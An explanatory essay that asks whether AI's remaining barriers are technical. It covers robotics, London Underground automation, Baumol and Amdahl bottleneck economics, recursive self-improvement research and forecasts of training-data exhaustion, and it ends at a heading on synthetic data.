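# Are the Hardest Remaining Problems in AI Technical? Robotics, Data and Reliability Compared

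## What makes a barrier technical

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write software, prove theorems and answer specialist questions in many academic fields, yet people still do most of the world's work. Researchers disagree about why. Some point to abilities that no system has yet, such as the dexterity to handle a crumpled shirt or the reliability to complete a long project without losing track of the goal. Others think that AI already has most of the abilities it needs, or soon will, and that law, institutions, cost and habit will hold it back for much longer.

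If research alone could remove the remaining barriers, rapid progress could change the economy within a few years, leaving governments little time to prepare. If the barriers lie in licences, contracts and old buildings, faster research will mostly produce capable systems that few people can use. Forecasts about AI therefore depend on distinguishing these kinds of barriers, which people often do by intuition.

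### A counterfactual test

A more careful test is to imagine that a system with the right abilities exists tomorrow, while laws, prices, buildings and habits stay the same. An obstacle that would disappear is a technical barrier, and one that would remain because of law, institutions, costs or habits is a non-technical barrier. Some obstacles are neither, because they come from physical limits, such as the time a process takes or the supply of a resource.

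Folding laundry is an easy case. A person picks a shirt out of a basket, finds the shoulders by feel and folds it in a few seconds. A machine has to do the same with cloth that never lies the same way twice. Give a household a machine that can do this and the laundry gets folded, since no statute forbids it and no regulator has to approve it. The barrier is technical. (The machine might cost as much as a car, in which case a cost barrier was standing behind the technical one all along. Obstacles often queue up like this.)

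If doctors can measure a drug's effect only after three months, a clinical trial of that drug has to last at least that long. An AI system might pick a better molecule, find the patients sooner and analyse the results in an afternoon, but the three months would still have to pass. Repealing the law that requires the trial would not help anyone learn sooner whether the drug works. A perfect simulation of the human body would make the wait unnecessary and turn this into a technical problem, but nobody has one, and building one would presumably take a great many trials.

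Electricity and computer chips are limits of supply. A capable system that runs in data centres can serve only as many users as those data centres can handle. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that shortages of energy and data could slow AI's progress before 2030. Only the shortage of training data is technical under the test, because a system that already had the abilities would not need the data but would still need electricity.

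### The trains that still have drivers

The London Underground is a common example of a non-technical barrier. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay by Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang in The Gradient, quotes the writer Callum Williams as saying that the drivers earn close to twice the national median, although technology that could partly or wholly replace them has existed for decades. Victoria line trains have run under automatic control since 1968, with an operator in the cab, and London's Docklands Light Railway carries passengers without a driver.

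A "driverless" train can mean several things. Bull's *The Political Myth of the Driverless Tube Train* sets out the four grades railway engineers use. At grade 1, a driver does nearly everything. At grade 2, which much of the Underground has already reached, the train drives and stops itself, while the driver closes the doors and takes over when something goes wrong. At grade 3, an attendant elsewhere on the train replaces the driver, and at grade 4, the train needs no staff on board.

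The barriers to grade 4 in London are mostly civil engineering problems. With no staff on board, other safeguards have to keep passengers off the track and give them a way out in a fire. UK rules currently require platform edge doors, and new metro tunnels have walkways. London's deep lines run in narrow single tunnels without walkways, and some of their platforms curve so sharply that straight-sided carriages would hit the doors. Bull points out that trains of two different designs use the same platforms at Turnham Green, so no single set of doors would line up with both.

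Transport for London (TfL), the public body that runs the network, estimated the cost of driverless trains in a leaked business case of August 2020. Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'* reports that bringing the whole network to grade 4 would require more than £7 billion of capital spending, with a net cost of £5.6 billion after extra revenue and savings on running costs. The case is stronger when a line is due for new trains and signals anyway. Hawkins (2020), in *Driverless Trains on London Underground*, summarises the same document and compares London with line 1 of the Paris Metro, which went driverless in 2013 and should earn back its cost in 15 years. The Paris line has shallow, wide tunnels, short distances between stations and mostly straight platforms.

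Politicians have tended to blame the unions instead, and the unions have given them reason to. Bennett's *Union warns of industrial action over driverless Tube trains* reports that the largest rail union answered a mayoral candidate's automation pledge in January 2026 by threatening mass industrial action. But the mayor, Sadiq Khan, ended work on the idea in late 2024 citing a cost of billions of pounds for each line, according to The Independent's *TfL axes plans for driverless trains across London Underground*. Bull also doubts that automation would end strikes, since signallers, station staff and control-room staff can strike too.

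A flawless train-driving program would not widen TfL's tunnels, so the example passes as a non-technical barrier, but only if "the right abilities" means driving. Drivers also watch the doors, deal with breakdowns and look after passengers in an emergency, and London would be spending much of that £7 billion on construction to make up for the absence of a person. A machine that could free a trapped coat and lead several hundred people down a dark tunnel would make some of the rebuilding unnecessary. Nobody has built that machine, so the barrier is partly technical.

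Describing the imagined system by the whole job, rather than only the part a machine can already do, avoids this confusion. Anyone who says "the technology exists" should be able to say which of the worker's duties it covers.

### Barriers to what?

An obstacle is an obstacle to something, and arguments about AI's limits frequently run together three different targets.

One target is automating most cognitive work, the work people do by reading, thinking, writing and talking. This is roughly what many people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), although definitions differ. A more demanding target is automating all work, including physical work such as nursing, plumbing and construction. The third target is faster economic growth, which is measured by output rather than ability. Ramani and Wang choose this target in their essay and note that income per head in the world's leading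 economy has never had a trend growth rate above three per cent a year.

A problem can block one of these without affecting another. Laundry is an obstacle to automating all work, but not to automating cognitive work. Automating it in people's homes would barely change measured growth, because the statistics leave out unpaid housework. The dexterity it requires could matter more, because builders and carers need it too. The three-month trial need not prevent the automation of all the thinking in drug research, but it slows growth to the extent that growth depends on new medicines. London's train drivers are a real exception to the automation of all work, but there are far too few of them to affect the growth of a national economy.

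Some disagreements about barriers arise because people have different goals for AI in mind. A roboticist who calls physical skill the great unsolved problem and a software engineer who expects AGI within three years may hold the same beliefs about what machines will be able to do in 2029. They would quickly discover this if each said which goal the barrier stands in the way of.

### Hard problems and bottlenecks

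A hard problem is one that capable people have worked on for a long time without solving. A bottleneck is the step that limits the speed of a whole process, however fast the other steps become. People who ask for AI's "hardest remaining problem" usually want to know about bottlenecks, but a problem can easily be one without being the other.

Suppose a drug study takes nine months of design, paperwork and analysis, plus three months of waiting for the effect. If AI makes the nine months' work a hundred times faster, that work takes less than three days, but the study still takes a little over three months. The bottleneck is now the waiting, which isn't hard. Conversely, a conjecture in pure mathematics may be extremely hard to prove even though no product, service or decision depends on the proof.

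"Hard problem" also has a looser sense in the literature. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reviews a list drawn up for AI2050, a philanthropic programme funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The list includes both technical and non-technical problems, from the scientific limits of current systems to economic disruption, geopolitics, governance and the philosophical upset of living alongside AI. Each is on the list because society has to get it right for AI to have turned out well by 2050. That is a sensible criterion for a research programme, but it does not identify which problems are slowing AI down.

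### How developers make current models

The order in which AI systems gain abilities depends a good deal on how developers build the systems. Most of these systems are large language models, which are networks of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that take in text (and often images) and produce text.

Training begins with pretraining. The developer collects an enormous body of text and has the model predict it one piece at a time, where a piece is a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece, and the training program computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. If the model gave the correct piece a 20% chance, the penalty is about 1.6; at 90% it is about 0.1. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty,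 and repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. Predicting text well takes grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, so the model learns all of these. The knowledge and skills it can gain this way depend on what people have written down.

Post-training is a group of methods applied after pretraining. Developers show the model examples of good answers and use people's ratings to make it more helpful. The method most relevant to barriers is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For example, the model might attempt a mathematics problem sixteen times. A program compares each final answer with the known one, and training then adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. For software, the check is whether the code passes its tests.

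Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write out solutions, so a system can become better at a task than the people whose text it learned from. But the method needs an easy, trustworthy check and problems that the model can already solve some of the time, because if every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, with the largest gains in mathematics, software and science. Answers in mathematics and software are also the easiest to check. A folded shirt or a sound business decision is harder to score automatically, and there is much less text on how to produce either.

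### What systems can do in late 2026

Several supposed barriers have fallen quickly. In July 2025, the institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the best models solved very few of them. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%. That figure is the company's own and is for a second version of the set, so it is not strictly comparable with the results at launch.

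Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The benchmark consists of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. ARC Prize designed them to be manageable for people but not for AI systems. The leading models scored below 1% when it was released in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that Astra had reached 62.7% by 3 September.

That is the result on ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and determines what it can carry over from one move to the next. OpenAI advertises 99.9%, which comes from a harness with memory features that OpenAI designed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its scores, with no change to its weights, once it could keep its previous reasoning and condense its history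 when that grew too long. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but a low score may still reflect the set-up of a test as well as a missing ability.

Leech and colleagues reviewed the literature up to January 2023 and warned that many of their specific claims about AI's limits might be out of date within a year or two. Any list of technical barriers written today should probably carry the same warning. Even so, a high benchmark score shows less than it seems to. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, and much paid work is not of this kind.

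The newest results, from November 2026, are uneven. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a composite of many tests. Astra scores five points higher than its predecessor on that composite but no higher on the same firm's index of coding agents. Its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses at a factual question when it does not know the answer, is 59%. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the model answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis correctly on all five attempts. It failed at least once on the other 37.5%, which would matter to an employer.

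AI is also improving at physical work, though it started from further behind. The leading language models already manage most of the basic tasks on Artificial Analysis's preview test of how well they understand, plan and act in the real world, and the firm is writing harder ones. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a success rate of 96%. About one attempt in 25 failed, even though sorting parts on a production line is much more orderly than emptying a laundry basket.

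## How one step that resists automation can hold back the rest

In a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Ramani and Wang apply the idea of a bottleneck to the whole economy. They argue that AI's hardest problems set the limit on its economic effect, no matter how well AI does on the easier ones.

Their illustration is an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction. People still want buildings, and think-pieces are a poor substitute, so construction takes a growing share of spending and the economy may only double in size. They note in a footnote that the exact figure depends on how demand for each product responds to prices and incomes.

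### Baumol's quartet and the model built on it

The economist William Baumol described this pattern in the 1960s. His best-known example, developed with William Bowen, is a Schubert string quartet, which takes as many players and minutes to perform now as when Schubert wrote it. Factories meanwhile produce more per worker every decade and can afford higher wages. Concert halls have to raise pay too, or their musicians will leave, but the halls get no more music for the money. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods such as televisions. If people keep buying both, a growing share of spending goes to the part of the economy where productivity barely rises, and average growth slows. Ramani and Wang see the same pattern in healthcare and education, which have taken up more of people's income as food and manufactured goods have become cheaper.

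Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, turned Baumol's idea into a model of automation. They suggest that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". They applied this to research as well as production. Ramani and Wang give an example from research, in which a scientist's job consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. Even if AI writes the summaries instantly, someone still has to do the pipetting before there is anything new to summarise.

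The argument needs four premises:

1. Some steps are essential, so there is no output without them.
2. Doing more of the other steps is a poor substitute for these.
3. AI does not improve the essential steps.
4. People cannot reorganise the work so that it needs less of them.

All four claims apply to particular kinds of work at particular times. The pipetting example, for instance, no longer holds once a laboratory buys a robot that can pipette.

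### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Suppose a job takes 100 hours and AI does half of it 100 times faster. Fifty hours shrink to half an hour, the other fifty stay as they were, and the job now takes 50.5 hours. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half the work is sped up 100 times, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2. If 90% of the work is sped up that much, the factor is about 9, and with 99% it is about 50. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run on many processors.

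The share of the work that AI can do usually matters more than how fast AI does it. If AI does half of a 100-hour job a hundred times faster, the whole job takes 50.5 hours. Making that half instantaneous would save another half hour, while extending the hundredfold speed-up to 90% of the job would save almost 40 hours.

Even a doubling would be a very large change. An economy that doubled in ten years would grow by about 7% a year, more than twice the 3% that Ramani and Wang treat as the historical ceiling. By their standard, a fast enough change would transform even the economy of think-pieces and buildings. So their conclusion also depends on AI spreading slowly or leaving well over half of the economy untouched.

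The economist Matt Clancy says that an economy that cannot automate every step of invention gets "no acceleration at all". His claim is about the long-run growth rate, so it is compatible with a one-off fiftyfold gain after which growth returns to its old pace. Most people living through such a gain would probably not be disappointed.

### How easily one input replaces another

Amdahl's law assumes that the job always needs the same amount of each step. Economists relax this assumption with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. The standard formula is the constant-elasticity production function. For two equally weighted inputs, A and B, output is

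Y = (0.5 × A^ρ + 0.5 × B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If both inputs equal 1, output is also 1. The effect of AI multiplying A by 100 while B stays the same depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or about 2. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and output rises to (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1)², or about 30, which is fifteen times as much.

If the elasticity is below one, the scarce input limits output. At 0.5, for example, output can't rise above 2 while B stays at 1, however much A is added. If the elasticity is above one, an economy can grow without limit by adding only the plentiful input. Much of the disagreement between economists who expect bottlenecks and those who expect explosive growth is about whether the relevant elasticity is above or below one.

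### Reorganising the work

The calculation above keeps every worker in the same job, but in practice some would move. Suppose one worker makes A, another makes B, and either can do both jobs. If AI makes work on A a hundred times faster and the elasticity is 0.5, output is highest when the two spend an eleventh of their combined time on A and the rest on B. Output then rises to 3.3, compared with 2 if neither worker moves.

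| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if workers stay in place | Gain if workers can move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 51 |

Moving people raises the limit from 2 to 4 at an elasticity of 0.5, but does not remove it. The table assumes that people can change occupations immediately, even from columnist to bricklayer.

People can also change how they do a task. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary study of American growth, give the example of tilling soil, which farmers once did by hand, later with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Tilling is as essential as ever but now needs little labour. Nobody has found a way for Baumol's quartet to perform Schubert faster, but recording lets millions of people hear one performance, so the players' labour limits only live listening.

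Ramani and Wang compare bottlenecks to a limit in parallel computing that they attribute to Gustafson's law, which is better known as a reply to Amdahl's law. John Gustafson pointed out that people with a faster computer tend to run bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner, so the part that cannot be sped up becomes a smaller share of the total. Something similar could happen in research. If analysis takes almost no effort, a group that has to wait three months for a drug trial can measure far more about each patient and learn more in that time. The premise that work cannot be reorganised is the weakest of the four over decades, though it may hold well enough over a few years.

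### When the automated share keeps rising

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, a single round of automation has very different effects from continuing automation. If AI takes over a batch of research tasks and then stops advancing, the output of ideas jumps but its long-run growth rate stays the same, provided the elasticity is below one and past discoveries help new ones less than proportionally.

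Now suppose AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. A fixed number of researchers then concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks. At 5% a year, the number of researchers per remaining task doubles in about 14 years. Growth can then continue at a steady exponential rate without adding researchers, although people are still essential. If AI eventually does everything in the production of ideas, incomes in the model become infinite in a finite time. This couldn't happen in a real economy, but it shows how much growth depends on whether AI can do the last few tasks.

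History fits better with automation as a continuing process. Jones and Tonetti estimate how the American private business sector would have grown if machines had improved as they did after 1950, but people had used them only for the tasks that machines already performed that year. They find that 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that additional labour and capital do not explain) up to 2023 would have disappeared. Better machines on a fixed list of tasks would have added little growth, as the bottleneck argument predicts. Most of the growth came from using machines for new tasks.

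The 87% is a rough figure. To find out which tasks people had automated in which years, Jones and Tonetti queried ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". They also had to choose an elasticity.

Their projections depend strongly on the pace of automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, the model produces infinite incomes around 2060. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between the two camps to weak links, the economists' term for essential tasks that hold back total output. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) instead disputes the pace of automation. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones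 considers, on the grounds that automation will come earlier. A growth model can't settle whether it will, because that depends on what AI will be able to do.

### Cheap effort and scarce judgement

AI may also get around a bottleneck by brute force. Suppose a research project depends on a scientist's judgement about which of a thousand ideas to pursue. If trying an idea costs almost nothing, an AI system can try all thousand, and the project no longer depends on that judgement. In the model, the elasticity of substitution between the AI's effort and the scientist's judgement would then be well above one.

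Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, is sceptical, observing that computers invert matrices at enormous speed while people still decide which matrix to invert. But in his example, the result does not show whether the choice was right. Where a quick test can show this, as with code that either runs faster or doesn't, trying every option is a real alternative to choosing well.

Optimising the training of AI models is close to an ideal task for brute force, but AI systems have so far achieved only modest results. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, studied this using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimates that human contributors needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further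 one per cent of speed, or about $2,500 at an assumed wage, though it stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. Most of those hours went on ideas that failed, which is the kind of work one would like to automate. In a test that predates GPT-6 Astra, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay for about four per cent of improvement at the human rate, and they made only small contributions.

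*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent in research to a robot that helps to pick apples. Several prominent researchers have noticed that agents mostly take the low-hanging fruit. A robot that can reach only the lower branches saves a lot of labour at first, but once it has stripped them, more robots of the same height will not help. Taller robots will help, and each new model is a little taller than the last.

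### The missing measurements

Nobody has directly measured the elasticity of substitution between the tasks that AI can do and those it cannot. Jones and Tonetti assume a value of 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. One pooled analysis of such studies gives a mean of 0.3, and two more recent papers give 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's model, these figures are upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because part of the observed replacement comes from machines taking over tasks that people used to do.

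Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that a desktop machine has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, the share of income spent on computers should rise as computing gets cheaper. In the United States, that share has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, which points to an elasticity of substitution below one between computers and other inputs.

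This evidence is suggestive, but the share rose during the late 1990s even as computing power became much cheaper, presumably because businesses were finding new tasks for computers. AI could make the share rise again, and the statistics that Jones and Tonetti used date from 2024, before most of the current spending on AI data centres.

Others think the elasticity could be high. Barnett argued in 2025 that if remote work easily replaces on-site work, AI that performs remote work could raise output enormously. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that an elasticity measured across the whole economy today cannot show whether a bottleneck exists. An average can hide one task that has no substitute. Firms today can replace many site visits with video calls, so an economist studying these firms would find substitution easy. Once they had replaced every visit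 they could, the remaining visits would be for jobs like mending boilers, and the old estimate would no longer apply. The objection also applies to low estimates, since they too come from a mix of tasks that AI is about to change.

### When the work is AI research itself

Ramani and Wang wrote that the most common reply to their essay was that AI would soon automate AI research, improve itself rapidly and then solve the other problems. They called this "a narrow path to tread", because many of the same obstacles apply to automating AI research. The reply has become stronger since 2023, because AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies. Two papers from September 2026, one of them co-written by Ramani, examine this argument.

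*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the more optimistic of the two papers about how far automation could go, and the more alarmed. It is about whether AI could compress years of its own progress into months. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They list four things that could slow such progress: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes, such as training runs of three months or more.

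The main calculation about diminishing returns uses a quantity, r, which compares the growth in research labour that better AI provides with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If r is above one, progress accelerates. Historical estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, although in two of the three the 90% range includes values below one. At the average of these estimates, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster in about a year and a half.

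That calculation starts after AI has taken over all of AI research and assumes no other bottleneck appears, so it cannot show whether a task that resists automation would stop the process.

Chan and colleagues conclude that tasks that resist automation would not necessarily rule out an intelligence explosion, provided that automation is fast enough. Their evidence, which they describe as indirect, is a theoretical model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, two of whom also co-wrote the newer paper. The model shows that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle lead to explosive growth despite bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues are mainly concerned with an explosion driven by software alone, so the result does not quite fit their scenario. They also admit that they have no empirical data on which tasks will remain hard to automate, or how much those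 tasks would slow progress. This is the central unknown in the bottleneck argument, and the theoretical model does not resolve it.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure how strongly AI progress now feeds back on itself. Better AI makes research more productive, which leads to more efficient algorithms and so to better AI. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If the product is above one, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power. If it is below one, each improvement leads to a smaller one and the effect fades.

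Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Using rough estimates for the other links, they calculate that the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the figure has been around 9%. This comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working four times faster with AI, a gain that is then spread over the 16 points models had gained since early 2025. At that rate, each point eventually produces about 0.6 of another point. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But they also think the effect of each point is increasing, so they do not rule out the loop sustaining itself in the near future.

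The researchers model a hard-to-automate component using something close to Amdahl's law. Suppose training a model requires two processes, and AI reduces the computation needed for only one of them. Progress is rapid at first, because the improving process accounts for much of the total computation. As its share shrinks, the other process accounts for nearly all of the total and the acceleration stalls, unless AI starts to improve that process too. The researchers call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new model architectures.

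Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the authors, call the calibration "very loose" in their note *Economics of recursive self-improvement* and do not find the evidence for any proposed bottleneck overwhelming. That seems fair. The current numbers are some evidence against an acceleration already under way, but very little evidence about whether one step will prevent it later.

### How to tell that a step is binding

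A direct way to test whether one step is holding back the rest is to change it and measure the effect on the whole process. For example, a company could give some of its research teams twice as much computing power, others twice as many researchers, and others both, then compare their progress to see which of the two is holding them back. Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind with randomly assigned resources. Because it would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of additional people, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress in each case, as cheaper alternatives.

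Suppose a manager expects 5% more progress from twice the researchers, 60% from twice the computing power and 70% from both. Computing power is then the bottleneck, and AI that does the work of researchers will add little until computing power grows. If instead doubling either one alone achieves almost nothing but doubling both achieves a great deal, the two are strong complements, and a shortage of computing power will soon limit the gains from speeding up the researchers' work. Past data have not settled which case is closer to reality. Whitfill and Wu made an earlier attempt to estimate how easily computing power and labour can replace each other in AI research, but the results were inconclusive.

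How a company divides its spending is a less direct test of which step holds back the rest. As AI makes the other steps cheaper, a step that is hard to replace should take a growing share of total cost, as concerts do in Baumol's account. Under standard assumptions, if a company minimises its costs, the share it spends on an input equals the percentage gain in output from 1% more of that input. The shares at least reflect what the company believes is holding it back, but they can mislead if managers are wrong or if a step is slow for reasons that money cannot change, such as a waiting period.

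Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on how much of any developer's research budget is spent on running AI systems that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, but that could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%.

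## Whether training data limits further progress

A shortage of training data could also limit AI progress. Developers train each generation of models on more text than the last, while the amount of text on the web grows by only a few per cent a year. "Running out of data" can mean three different things, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Taken most literally, the claim that training data limits progress means that the stock of human text is finite, so a developer who has trained a model on every useful page has no more to add. Text from another source would solve this, as would learning more from the existing pages.

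People also use the phrase to mean that the useful data for a particular skill does not exist. Much of what a good nurse or negotiator knows has not been written down, and robots lack recordings of physical action to learn from. Someone has to record people using the skill, or build a setting in which a model can practise it, because more web pages on other subjects would not help. Useful data can also be lacking for subjects that are easy to write about. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia.

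Others mean that models need far more examples than a person does. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 20 years would get through fewer than 900 million words. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 12 trillion words, roughly 14,000 times as many. The comparison is loose because people also learn by looking and touching, and Llama 3 covers more subjects than any person does. A more efficient way of learning would solve this problem and make the other two much less serious.

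### Counting the world's text

The best-known estimates come from the research institute Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) counted high-quality text, such as books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and filtered web pages, separately from other text. They put the stock of it at about 9 trillion words, growing by 4–5% a year. The largest training set already had 2 trillion words, and training sets were growing by more than 50% a year. They concluded that developers would probably use up the high-quality text before 2026, and their central estimates of the date were in 2024.

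Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised *Will we run out of data?* using a different method. They estimated that Google's index contains about 250 billion pages, and used Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, to estimate an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page. A token, the unit of text a model reads, averages about four bytes, or 0.8 of an English word. These figures imply about 440 trillion tokens in the index. Their simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

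Much of this raw stock is too poor to be worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text after removing duplicates. They also estimate that training a model on the usable text several times can be equivalent to having up to five times as much text. If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable and repetition makes it count as three times as much text, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens. This matches their published estimate, which has a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

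### When training sets catch up

Suppose the effective stock stays fixed at 300 trillion tokens, while the largest training set starts 2024 at 10 trillion tokens and grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, the historical rate in the revised paper.

| Start of year | Largest training set (trillions of tokens) |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 |
| 2025 | 24 |
| 2026 | 58 |
| 2027 | 138 |
| 2028 | 332 |

The training set catches up with the stock at the end of 2027. The number of years this takes is log(stock ÷ training set) ÷ log(growth factor), which here is log 30 ÷ log 2.4, or 3.9.

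Because training sets grow exponentially, even a large error in the estimated stock changes the date little. Doubling the stock to 600 trillion tokens would delay it by less than ten months, and a stock of 1,000 trillion would last until early 2029. The growth rate matters more. If training sets grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, 300 trillion tokens would last until 2032.

The full model, which also allows for limits on computing power, has a median date of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. This assumes that developers choose the mix of model size and text that gives the best result for their computing budget. In practice, they often train a smaller model on more text because smaller models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using five times as many tokens per weight would bring the date forward to 2027, and a hundred times as many would have brought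 it forward to 2025.

### How the forecasts have held up

The 2022 paper predicted demand for text roughly correctly but underestimated the supply. In the year the paper had predicted, Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 12 trillion words, which was more than the paper's central estimate of all the high-quality text in existence. Developers still did not run out of text. By then, other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than curated collections, which raised Epoch's estimate of the stock fivefold. They had also found that models could train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five.

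The 2022 paper also warned that AI progress might slow down. Progress has instead sped up, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The first models trained to reason at length before answering appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Much of this improvement came from reinforcement learning and longer computation, which need little new human text.

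It's too early to judge the 2024 revision, since its interval has only just begun and leading developers often keep the size of their training sets secret. Computing power allows a rough check. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, released by xAI in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Villalobos and colleagues expect the text to run out when training runs reach about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times as many. At the current growth rate of fivefold a year, training runs would reach that size just under three years after Grok 4, again in 2028. But this checks only the estimate of demand for text and assumes that their estimate of the stock is right.

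Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that, on current trends, the supply of internet data will not keep up with what AI needs after 2028, even if progress does not speed up. They take this forecast from the 2024 paper and add no new evidence for it. The date is still a reasonable estimate of when developers will have used most of the public text, but it is a much weaker guide to when AI will stop improving.

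More text is in private hands. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, and that using all of this text would delay the date by about a year and a half. The obstacles to using it are privacy, law and ownership by competing companies, none of which is technical. The Decoder reports Epoch estimates that images, video and audio could triple the available data, which would delay the date by 15 months in the worked example.

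### Going over the same text again

The 300 trillion tokens already include an allowance for repetition, so repetition can't extend the stock again. The allowance comes from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who fitted a formula in which each extra pass over the text helps a little less than the last but never does harm.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) that repeating training data eventually does harm. They trained small models on only 200 million tokens of web text. After too many passes, the models fitted the training text so closely that they became worse at predicting new text. Making the models larger did not fix this, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff and colleagues had acknowledged such cases but left most of them out when fitting their formula.

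The remedy was stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. With weight decay at about 30 times the usual strength, larger models again did better, and the best results came from 8 to 16 passes over the data. How much repetition helps therefore depends partly on the training method, and developers may not yet have found the best one.

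### Synthetic data and model collapse

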